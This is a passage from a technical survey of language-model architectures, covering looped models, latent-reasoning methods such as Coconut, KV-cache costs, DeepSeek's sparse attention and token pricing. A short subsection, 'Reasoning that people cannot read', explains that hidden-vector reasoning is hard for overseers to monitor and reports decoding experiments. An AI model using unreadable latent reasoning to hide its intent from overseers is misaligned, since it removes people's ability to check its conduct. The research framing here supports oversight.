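A likely explanation is that storing facts takes parameters, whereas reasoning often repeats the same operation. To answer where a novel's author was born, for example, a model has to retrieve the author first and then the birthplace. If an ordinary transformer finds the author in layer 15 but stores the birthplace in layer 10, layer 10 has already run by the time the model needs it. A looped model can run layer 10 again with the author's name already in its state. Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments support this explanation, since Ouro was better at using knowledge but didn't store more of it.

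Meta's comparison fits the pattern. The looped model did equally well on reasoning but scored almost 13 points lower on TriviaQA, though it had trained on half as much text, which may explain part of that gap. Schwethelm and colleagues found that ordinary models were best at recalling facts at every budget, while differences on arithmetic and reasoning were no larger than those between repeated training runs. When they fitted φ to performance on factual questions instead of overall loss, it rose from 0.46 to 0.58, and for reading comprehension it was 0.71. Overall loss therefore overstated how much looping hurts performance on both kinds of task, even recall. The reasoning results were too noisy to fit, so it is unclear whether the same holds for reasoning.

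SMELT helps separate the effect of looping from the effect of having fewer parameters. Its largest and sparsest looped model beat an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters on tests of world knowledge as well as in the other categories. This suggests that weak recall comes from storing fewer parameters, not from looping itself. The looped models also generally scored higher on benchmarks than ordinary models with the same loss would be expected to.

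## Passing hidden states from token to token

In a looped model, as in an ordinary transformer, the last layers' output at one position can reach the first layers at the next only as a written token. Recurrence along the text removes this bottleneck by using a vector from a late layer at one position as input at the next, without turning it into a token. The number of dependent steps then grows with the length of the text, as it does in written reasoning, but training can no longer process all positions in parallel.

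### What a vector can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry at most 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the rules of language keep written reasoning well below its limit, and that hidden vectors may hold noise and spurious correlations as well as useful results. The vector also adds no new facts, because the model computes it from text it already has.

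Experiments suggest that models use little of the extra information a vector can carry compared with a single token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found that a hidden vector's influence on the answer is often concentrated in a few directions. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) studied Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training. It feeds back an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, so one input could in principle represent several possible next words. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, however, the weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about a quarter of a bit. Most of the mixtures were almost single tokens, and the model processed them almost exactly like the most likely token alone.

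### Coconut

Most current work on the idea goes back to Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), developed at Meta. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode, where the last layer's vector at each position becomes the input at the next position, in place of a token embedding. After a fixed number of these latent steps, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer.

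Training starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with latent ones in stages, beginning with the first. The loss counts only the remaining text, so a latent step only has to help predict what follows, not reproduce the step it replaces. With n latent steps, each training example takes n + 1 forward passes in sequence, one for each new vector and one for the remaining text.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProsQA, a logic test they created. ProsQA lists invented rules such as "every shumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two categories someone belongs to, so the model has to find a path through the network of rules. The table gives accuracy in percent.

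| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Staged training, learned filler tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Staged training, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On GSM8K, Coconut took 0.09 seconds per question, compared with 0.26 for written steps. On ProsQA it was also far more accurate. Hao and colleagues concluded that one vector can hold several candidate next steps, so the model can explore several paths at once instead of committing to one. In their example, the most likely category after one latent step had a probability of 0.33, but after the second step a category on a different branch was the most likely, with a probability of 0.87.

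### How much the recurrence contributes

The last two rows of the table cast doubt on that explanation. Filler tokens are the same for every question and carry nothing from one step to the next, yet the version with fillers scored almost as well on ProsQA. Aswal and colleagues repeated the comparison and got 98.0% for Coconut and 95.4% for fillers. The supposed signs of parallel search appeared in both models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues deleted the latent steps from four trained Coconut models, and no model's score fell by more than one point.

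In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained each model to answer directly, with written steps and with latent steps, so all three modes had the same training data. Coconut's latent mode did no better on ProsQA than direct answers. Its advantage on this test therefore comes from staged training on written solutions, not from recurrence. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) explains Coconut's uneven results by a trade-off in which low certainty helps a model explore but lets errors build up in exact calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result weakens the evidence for this explanation, because its main example of successful exploration is Coconut's ProsQA score.

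However, models can learn to depend on latent steps. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent steps and 13.8% without them. Its vectors also showed signs of holding several candidates. A pretrained model can apparently find a shortcut to the answer before latent steps become useful. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that latent chains in a GPT-2 run lost responsiveness, its measure of faithful reasoning, at the training stage that removed their last written step or one stage earlier.

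Recurrence seems to help on arithmetic. Coconut beat filler tokens by 10.0 points in the original experiment and by 9.3 in Aswal and colleagues' replication. Removing the latent steps from the replication's finished model lowered its score by 28 points, but that model had never learned to answer without them, so the comparison with fillers is fairer. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode models, however, Coconut's latent mode scored within a point of direct answers even on arithmetic, and 19 to 29 points below written steps, though training one model for all three modes may have weakened the latent one.

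The gain also shrank in larger models. Compared with direct answers, Coconut added 17.6 points on GSM8K for GPT-2, 5.7 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.4 for one with 8 billion. Hao and colleagues suggest that more pretraining on language makes it harder to switch to reasoning in hidden states. They also gave the Llama models half as many latent steps as GPT-2 and less training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, but the results don't support the idea that the benefit grows with scale.

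Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped latent steps between unrelated questions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 3.4 points, while swapping written steps lowered it by 19 to 50 points. But they had fine-tuned the models on a logic dataset, so the latent steps may never have become useful for MMLU's academic questions.

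CODI, a successor to Coconut, has better results. It trains a model to reason both in latent steps and in writing, and aligns the two modes' hidden vectors at a key token. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, the GPT-2 version matched written reasoning on arithmetic (42.2% against 41.6%) with 12 tokens instead of 31, counting latent steps as tokens. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 56.0%, against 59.4% for written reasoning.

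Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to latent steps than to written ones. Standard methods raise the probability of tokens that led to a correct answer, but *SLPO* (2026) explains that a model passes on a hidden vector without choosing among options, so there is no probability to raise. Several groups have proposed substitutes, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite one that performs about as well as written reasoning on mathematics benchmarks.

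### Why training becomes sequential

When a model is trained with hidden-state recurrence, the input at position 500 isn't available until the model has computed position 499. Mozer and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for any model that can apply an arbitrary update to its state indefinitely. Linear recurrent layers, covered in a later section, can still be trained in parallel because they restrict the update. Coconut keeps the number of sequential passes low by using only about six latent steps per question. If a model instead fed back its top vector at every position of a 4,096-token text, pretraining would need 4,096 sequential passes per text instead of one.

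The backward pass must also retrace these steps. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% per step falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% per step becomes almost 14,000 times larger. Even with few steps, Hao and colleagues saw the training loss spike when they introduced three latent steps at once.

One remedy is to supply the intermediate states during training. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a small extra layer generates short thoughts while the model processes a question. A second module compresses each thought into vectors, which the model adds to the next few input tokens near the bottom of its stack. Because the training data includes the correct thoughts, the program can insert them all beforehand and process the whole text in one pass. The method scored 42.2% on GSM8K, compared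 with 32.7% for Coconut, 34.1% for direct answers and 60.5% for written steps. It was 2.7 times as fast as writing out the steps. On a parity task, a model trained on sequences of at most 10 coin flips was 98% accurate on sequences of 10 to 100.

The method needs training examples that state each thought and the point in the question where it becomes possible. At inference, the model must still stop and recompute whenever a thought occurs. Because the state comes from written words, the method also loses most of the extra bandwidth that passing hidden states could provide.

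### The Recurrent Transformer

Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, keep hidden recurrence at every position but confine it to each layer. Each token's key and value come from the vector that leaves the layer instead of the one that enters it. Without the normalization steps,

k_i = K z_i and v_i = V z_i

where z_i is the layer's output at position i, and K and V are the usual key and value matrices. That output doesn't exist yet while position i is attending to itself, so the layer first computes a temporary key and value from its input. It discards them once z_i is ready and stores the new pair for later positions.

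In the shell game, position 2 could then read the arrangement the same layer computed at position 1, apply the next swap and store the result for position 3. For a 12-layer model and a text of 512 tokens, the longest chain of dependent layer steps grows from 12 to 523. A result from layer 12 still can't reach layer 1 at the next position, but the model keeps a key and value for every token, so it doesn't have to compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state.

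Attention also helps with gradients, because it connects every position directly to every earlier one, in addition to the long chain through the positions between them. Normalization and small residual updates keep gradients from exploding along the long chains. Oncescu and colleagues prove this at initialization for a simplified layer without a feed-forward step. They also report that longer chains have less influence in practice. This makes training stable, but it could also limit how well a model tracks a state through hundreds of updates, which depends on those chains.

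The main computational trick reduces memory traffic for N tokens from the order of N² to N log N, with the same result and the same number of attention FLOPs. A simple implementation reloads all earlier keys and values for each new position. But the queries depend only on the layer's input, which is known for the whole text, so the program can handle several positions per load. For example, once the layer has computed positions 1 to 4, the program can load their keys and values once and add their contributions to positions 5 to 8 at the same time. The trick wouldn't work for the earlier Feedback Transformer (2020), which sends the output of the whole model back to every layer, because later queries then depend on results that don't exist yet.

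The feed-forward step still has to process one position at a time. To keep the chip busy, Oncescu and colleagues trained on 512 texts at once, each 512 tokens long. That is about 262,000 tokens per update, roughly the limit above which larger batches make training less efficient for models of this size. At the same limit, only 64 texts of 4,096 tokens could be processed at once.

They trained models with 300 million parameters on web text, changing the width to keep the parameter count constant. The final losses were:

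| Layers | Transformer | Recurrent Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.917 | 2.860 |
| 12 | 2.896 | 2.867 |
| 24 | 2.892 | – |

The best recurrent model's loss is 0.032 nats lower than the best ordinary model's. The recurrent model has a quarter as many layers and is twice as wide, which halves the KV cache. The gap corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.2 under the exponent and irreducible loss of the Chinchilla formula, which is only a rough guide for different data. The comparison matches parameters but not training time, so the recurrent model would have to train at more than 80% of the ordinary model's speed to reach a lower loss in the same time.

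The published implementation is probably far from that. One forward pass through a layer of width 1,024 takes 82 milliseconds for a full batch on an Nvidia H100 chip. If the layer has the usual proportions, the pass needs about 6.6 trillion FLOPs, so the chip runs at less than a tenth of its peak 16-bit speed. Ordinary transformer training commonly reaches several times that fraction. Oncescu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and expect specialized code to help. They tested only two sizes, 150 and 300 million parameters, too narrow a range to show whether the gain is constant or grows with model size.

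| Design | What it feeds back | How it copes with sequential training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | The last layer's vector | Uses only a few latent steps | One extra pass per step, and written solutions for staged training |
| Thinking States | Vectors made from written thoughts | Inserts the correct thoughts beforehand | Annotated examples and lower bandwidth |
| Recurrent Transformer | Each layer's output, as keys and values | Reuses loaded keys and values for many positions | Large batches and poor use of the chip |
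| Blockwise recurrence | A state passed between blocks of text | Processes each block in parallel | Fixed depth within each block |

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but people can read it and look for signs of harmful intent. According to *Ulterior Motives* (2026), continuous thoughts "have no inherent textual interpretation", and Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a 2025 call by Korbak and colleagues to preserve reasoning that people can monitor. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted latent vectors from arithmetic problems into the nearest tokens, they could recover a known correct solution for 65% to 93% of the correct answers, depending on the model. In a problem about the time someone spent on puzzles, the intermediate results 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order. Without a known solution, they could still find and verify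 a line of reasoning for most correct answers, but only for a minority of wrong ones, which an overseer would most need to understand. Aswal and colleagues add that a readable pattern may play no part in producing the answer, as with the search patterns on ProsQA. All of this evidence comes from models of about a billion parameters or fewer with around six latent steps, and longer latent reasoning in a larger model could be much harder to decode.

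## The cost of generating text and cheaper attention

A model that reasons in writing gets its extra steps by generating more text, so the time each token takes limits how far it can reason. Much of that time is spent reading numbers from memory, including the keys and values of every earlier token. Several methods reduce the time attention takes. Most divide it by a constant factor, but a few change how it grows as the text gets longer.

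### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A transformer processes the prompt in parallel, a step called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a step called decoding. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decoding as limited by memory.

The difference comes from how often the chip can reuse each number it fetches. The roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to both phases, gives the attainable speed as

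speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak FLOPs per second, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs per byte read. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and accounts for two FLOPs per token. If b tokens go through the model in the same pass, the intensity is therefore b, a result that *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) derives for the output layer.

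An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it needs to do roughly 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Processing a 2,000-token prompt easily exceeds this ratio, but generating text for a single user takes only 1 operation per byte. For each token it generates, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 4.2 milliseconds to read its 14 GB of weights and only 0.014 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth therefore limits it to about 240 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic gets.

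Companies that serve models use their chips more efficiently by generating the next token for many users in the same pass, so the chip reads the weights only once for all of them. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) derives the batch size at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic, which is about 295 in this example. Larger batches make every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

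Batching doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity of attention, because every text has its own KV cache. For each earlier token, a head with 128 dimensions reads a 256-byte key and uses 256 FLOPs for the dot product, and the value needs about the same amount of each, so the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte for any number of users. Decoding is usually limited by memory and prefill by arithmetic, but according to *SPAD* (2025), large batches can make decoding limited by arithmetic, and very short or very long prompts can make prefill limited by memory.

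Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to widen. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. FLOPs, the unit used in the scaling laws, are therefore a poor guide to the cost of generating text. They can also understate growth in capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

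### The size of the KV cache

Each layer stores one key and one value per token for every key-value head, so its cache takes up

2 × tokens × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

With 32,768 tokens, 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, this is 2 × 32,768 × 32 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 512 MiB (a MiB is 2^20 bytes). The table compares this with three smaller designs, explained below.

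| Cache design | Per layer, 32,768 tokens | Per layer, 131,072 tokens | 32 layers, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 key-value heads | 512 MiB | 2,048 MiB | 16 GiB |
| 8 key-value heads | 128 MiB | 512 MiB | 4 GiB |
| One shared vector of 512 numbers | 32 MiB | 128 MiB | 1 GiB |
| 8 key-value heads, window of 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB | 16 MiB | 0.5 GiB |

In the first design, the cache for a single long text takes up more memory than all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. A chip with 80 GB of memory can hold the weights and the caches for three such texts, so each reading of the weights serves only three users. With 8 key-value heads, it can hold the caches for 15. A smaller cache therefore reduces the memory read per text both directly and by letting more texts share each reading of the weights.

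### Savings by a constant factor

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes exactly the same result as standard attention with less memory traffic. A straightforward program writes the scores for every pair of tokens to memory before applying softmax, and for 32,768 tokens these scores take up 2 GiB per head. FlashAttention processes the keys in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and, as *AVO* (2026) describes, keeps only a running maximum, a running sum and a partial output.

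If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, as in the first section, and the first block contains 1 and 0, the maximum so far is 1 and the sum of exponentials relative to it is 1 + e^(−1) = 1.37. When the 2 arrives, the program multiplies the old sum and output by e^(−1) to match the new maximum, then adds 1 to the sum, which gives 1.50. The weight of the new token is 1/1.50 = 0.67, the same as before, and the program never had to store all the scores.

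The number of FLOPs still grows with the square of the text length, so the speedup is a constant factor. Later versions mostly adapt the method to new hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that matrix multiplication on Nvidia's Blackwell chips is so fast that the exponentials in softmax are now a bottleneck, and that FlashAttention-4 replaces them with polynomial approximations. The remaining gains may be modest. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average throughput gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4, but the forward pass with a causal mask, which language models use in prefill, became 1.5% slower.

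Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one key-value head. If 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, the cache is a quarter of the size, and the chip uses each key and value four times per read. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) lists LLaMA 3 70B and QwQ-32B as models that use it.

Latent compression goes further by storing one short vector per token, from which learned matrices recover each head's keys and values. In multi-head latent attention, the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, all query heads share this vector. Compression takes more arithmetic but reads fewer bytes, which helps when memory access limits the chip's speed. The cache still grows by one entry per token, so with both methods its size stays proportional to the length of the text.

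### Windows that stop the growth

With a sliding window, a layer attends only to the last w tokens, so the cache and the work per token stop growing once the text is longer than w. Linear recurrent layers, covered in the next section, also limit both by using a fixed-size memory.

Information from before the window can still reach the current token through the layers, because tokens inside the window have already attended to earlier ones. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096, it can travel about 131,000 tokens. But it passes through many intermediate vectors on the way, which makes exact names and numbers hard to retrieve. Designers therefore often keep full attention in some layers. If one layer in four has full attention, the average cache per layer at 32,768 tokens is 44 MiB instead of 128 MiB. As the text grows, these layers take up nearly all the cache, and the saving approaches a constant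 factor of four.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

A window keeps tokens because they are recent. DeepSeek Sparse Attention keeps those that a small trained component, the lightning indexer, rates as relevant. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method. For a new token t, the indexer computes several short query vectors q_{t,j} and a weight w_{t,j} for each. It compares them with one stored key k_s for every earlier token s:

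I_{t,s} = Σ_j w_{t,j} · ReLU(q_{t,j} · k_s)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The layer then takes the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention only to them. In a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention reads one entry in 64. But the other entries must stay in memory, because the layer may select them for a later token.

DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus, in two stages. In the first stage, it kept full attention and froze everything except the indexer. For each token, it added up the attention weights across all heads, which shows how much the model relied on each earlier token, and trained the indexer's scores to match. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on token selection and trained all the parameters on another 943.7 billion tokens. The indexer still learned only by matching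 the attention weights, now just over the selected tokens, while the rest of the model learned from predicting the next token.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts. The two models received similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. However, the sparse model had trained on almost a trillion more tokens than the dense one, which could have made up for a small loss from sparsity.

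DeepSeek based its cost figures on measurements from its own service on H800 chips, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and reports a significant speedup on long texts. The saving depends on a token's position. The main attention's computation per token no longer increases as the text grows, but the indexer still scores every earlier token. For a text of length L, *ADIndex* (2026) gives the indexer's computation as proportional to L for each generated token and to L² for prefill.

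*IndexCache* (2026) describes the indexer as using an order of magnitude less computation than the main attention. If scoring a token takes a tenth of the work of attending to it, the total computation relative to full attention is 0.1 + 2,048/L for a context of L tokens. The saving is a factor of 2.9 at 8,192 tokens, 8.6 at 131,072 and 9.8 at a million. It grows with length over the range where most people use these models, but it can never exceed 10, so in the long run it is another constant factor.

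### Successors in 2026

The company Z.ai adopted the method in GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). Several groups have tried to reduce the indexer's overhead. IndexCache reuses selections in other layers, since neighbouring layers tend to pick similar tokens. *HISA* (2026) replaces the token-by-token scan with a hierarchical search. *AttentionIndex* (2026) uses an inverted-file index, a technique from search engines, and measures what share of the indexer's true top choices this index finds. *Multi-layer Indexer* reduces waiting time instead of computation. A layer uses the selection from an earlier layer, so its attention can start before its own indexer has finished.

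*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's successor model, shortens the list that the indexer has to scan. It alternates two kinds of layer. Compressed sparse attention uses learned weights to merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one, then runs the indexer on the merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and attends to all the merged entries. Because a token can read only blocks that are already complete, both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed. The table shows the smaller model, V4-Flash, with a text of 2^20 (about a million) tokens.

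| Type of layer | Layers | Compressed entries stored | Entries the indexer scores | Entries attention reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sparse | 21 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 512 + 128 recent tokens |
| Heavily compressed | 20 | 8,192 | None | 8,192 + 128 recent tokens |
| Sliding window | 2 | None | None | 128 recent tokens |

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOPs per generated token and 7% of its cache. For the larger V4-Pro, the figures are 27% and 10%. DeepSeek also estimates that the cache is about 2% the size of that in a common design with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and a calculation from the published settings confirms this. Each compressed entry has 64 numbers of 16 bits and 448 of 8 bits, or 576 bytes. That is 144 bytes per original token in a compressed sparse layer and 4.5 in a heavily compressed one, an average of about 74.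 The common design stores 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, so the ratio is 1.8%. The indexer's keys account for most of the difference from 2%.

These are very large savings, but doubling the text still doubles the number of entries in both main types of layer, so V4 has a much lower coefficient with the same linear growth. It is also hard to tell how much the compression reduces quality. V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks before post-training, but DeepSeek also changed the training data, the optimizer and the connections between layers.

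### Several tokens per pass

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decoding leaves idle. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first rejection and supplies the next token itself. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output probabilities are exactly those of the large model alone. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, drafting four tokens yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass.

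Multi-token prediction trains the model, through an extra module, to predict tokens beyond the next one. The module can then serve as the drafter. V4 has one such module. Both techniques give a constant-factor speedup, which shrinks when large batches already keep the chip busy. They can also interfere with other efficiency methods. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that alternative drafts need consistent compressed histories, because each cache entry in V4 depends on several tokens.

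### What cheaper attention gives up

Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, and some tasks seem to need that. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) studied how to find the most or least similar pair among n documents. Each document is a list of zeros and ones that records which key words it contains. Checking all pairs among 10,000 documents takes about 50 million comparisons. Alman and Yu proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, meaning that none can run in n^(2−ε) time for any ε > 0 once n is large enough.

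The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that no method solves hard logic puzzles much faster than trying every combination. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved it. If it holds, models with only sliding windows or a fixed-size memory cannot solve the task for large n in one reading. Alman and Yu show that a transformer can, using a single attention head with a feed-forward step before and after it to determine whether any pair exceeds a given level of similarity.

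The theorem leaves a lot of room for practical savings. It allows computing time to be cut by any constant factor, and it doesn't rule out DeepSeek's method, whose indexer still compares all pairs. The limit applies to total computing time, so a model with faster attention could still solve the problem by writing a very long answer. Alman and Yu suggest that plagiarism detection and matching people into teams involve the same problem, but they don't measure how often real requests involve it or how long a text has to be before the limit matters.

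Yang, Ackermann and colleagues (2024), in *Do Efficient Transformers Really Save Computation?*, found a different drawback by studying dynamic programming, in which a model solves a problem by writing down the answers to smaller problems, each of which may depend on much earlier answers. An ordinary transformer of constant size can do this for a text of any length L, if its numerical precision grows with log L. They compared it with two designs meant to reduce computation, the sparse transformer, which attends to a fixed pattern of positions, and the linear transformer, which replaces the cache with a fixed-size summary. Both can solve the same problems, but their vector length, D, must grow at least as fast as √L.

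This growth cancels the saving in computation. The linear transformer's computation is proportional to LD², so D = √L brings it back to L². The sparse transformer's computation grows as L√L × D + LD², which also becomes L². A text four times as long requires vectors twice as long and about four times as many parameters. A rough explanation for the linear transformer is that its summary holds on the order of D² numbers and needs room for about L earlier results.

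The sparse transformer does save computation on some problems. It can solve them with computation proportional to L√L if each step depends only on recent steps, or if the task is to evaluate an arithmetic expression. In experiments, the designs meant to save computation usually needed longer vectors as problems grew, while the ordinary transformer did not. The effect was stronger for finding the longest increasing subsequence, which requires looking far back, than for edit distance, which doesn't.

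These results don't carry over directly to DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Yang and colleagues' sparse design attends to the same positions regardless of the text, whereas DeepSeek's indexer can select any 2,048 tokens. Since each step in their problems depends on only a few earlier ones, a good indexer could in principle select all of those steps, but experiments would have to show whether training produces one that good.

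### From cheaper tokens to better answers

The savings from these remedies can be used to get better results from a model, most directly by letting it reason for longer, although none of the remedies makes a single forward pass more capable. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and increased the average number of tokens 4.5-fold. If tokens became 4.5 times cheaper, reasoning would cost what answering directly costs now. Similarly, DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which uses about a quarter as many parameters per token as V4-Pro, gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, although it remains behind on knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks.

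Reducing compute by a constant factor affects accuracy differently from slowing the growth of compute with length. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the reasoning doubles in length, a constant-factor reduction raises accuracy by the same amount at every compute budget. Attention over the whole text makes the total compute for a long answer grow with the square of its length, so doubling the budget allows only 1.4 times as many tokens. If compute per token stayed flat, doubling the budget would allow twice as many tokens, and accuracy would rise twice as fast with the logarithm of the budget. This would change how accuracy scales with compute per answer, but not with training compute.

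It applies only when reading the cache takes most of the time, which can happen early in a text. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 8 key-value heads, 32 layers and 15 users per chip, reading a user's cache takes longer than reading that user's share of the weights once the text exceeds about 7,000 tokens, which is less than the average length of the Qwen model's reasoning. V4 and other methods with a lower coefficient delay this point, V4 by a lot, but do not remove it.

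Reducing the compute needed to generate text also helps with reinforcement learning, which requires large numbers of generated answers. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute on V3.2's post-training, including reinforcement learning, as on its pretraining, and it describes full attention as an obstacle to post-training. If generating answers takes 80% of the compute for reinforcement learning, cutting that portion to a third allows 2.1 times as much reinforcement learning on the same budget.

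Finally, a developer can put the savings into pretraining. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens and then generates 6 trillion for its users. By the rules in the first section, training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOPs and generation 1.2 × 10^23. Halving the compute for generation frees enough to double the training text. The Chinchilla formula predicts that this would lower the loss by about 0.03 nats, or 0.02 with the later fit. The model stays small and takes little compute to run, but the gain is one-time and doesn't change the scaling exponent.

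### The price of a token and the price of a task

More efficient attention lowers the cost per token, but buyers care about the cost of a finished task. If the price per token falls by 40% and answers get twice as long, each task costs 20% more.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most careful recent estimate of token prices, combining about 21,000 list prices with a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, companies cut the prices of existing models by only about 7% a year. But new models were more capable at similar prices, so the price at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). This price fell only in 2025 and was flat from January to July 2026. Without six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the estimated fall is closer to 30% a year.

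Token prices can be a misleading guide to what a task will cost. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study of 336 comparisons in which the model with the lower list price cost more about a third of the time. In the tests of *Switchcraft* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano, despite its lower list price. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that when reasoning was switched on, reasoning tokens, which users may never read, made up a median of 94.7% of the cost.

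Programming agents have different costs because they repeatedly send the same growing text to the model. The provider can keep the text's KV cache and skip most of the prefill, so it charges less for this cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of such work at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. At low reasoning effort, cached input was 90% of the tokens but 27% of the bill. Newly generated text was less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill.

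Estimates of the price per completed task vary widely. Zhu could not establish whether it rose or fell, and withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper. The main problem was that the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, that estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, across all models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's task data covered only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest, too few to confirm or refute Epoch AI's estimate. The two estimates also measure different things. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months may see something like Epoch AI's figure, while one who stays with the same model will see hardly any decline.

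According to Gundlach and colleagues, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold each year, but the cost of running the latest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold each year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

Costs may be rising mainly because tasks are getting larger, as the earlier section on written reasoning suggested. An analysis from Redwood Research supports this with data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long they take people. Redwood divided the cost of an AI's successful attempts by what a person would charge for the same task. For tasks that a model completes half the time, this ratio has not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months. However, the ratio leaves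 out failed attempts. At a 50% success rate, including failures of similar length would roughly double the cost per completed task.

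## Linear recurrent layers and hybrid models

Sparse attention reads less of the KV cache, but the cache keeps growing with the text. A linear recurrent layer replaces the cache with a fixed-size matrix, so memory and computation per token stay the same however long the text gets. Some of these layers can also follow the shell game at any length and still train in parallel. Linear recurrent layers are weak at retrieving details from earlier in the text, so most developers who use them keep some attention layers as well, creating a hybrid model.

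### From a growing cache to a fixed matrix

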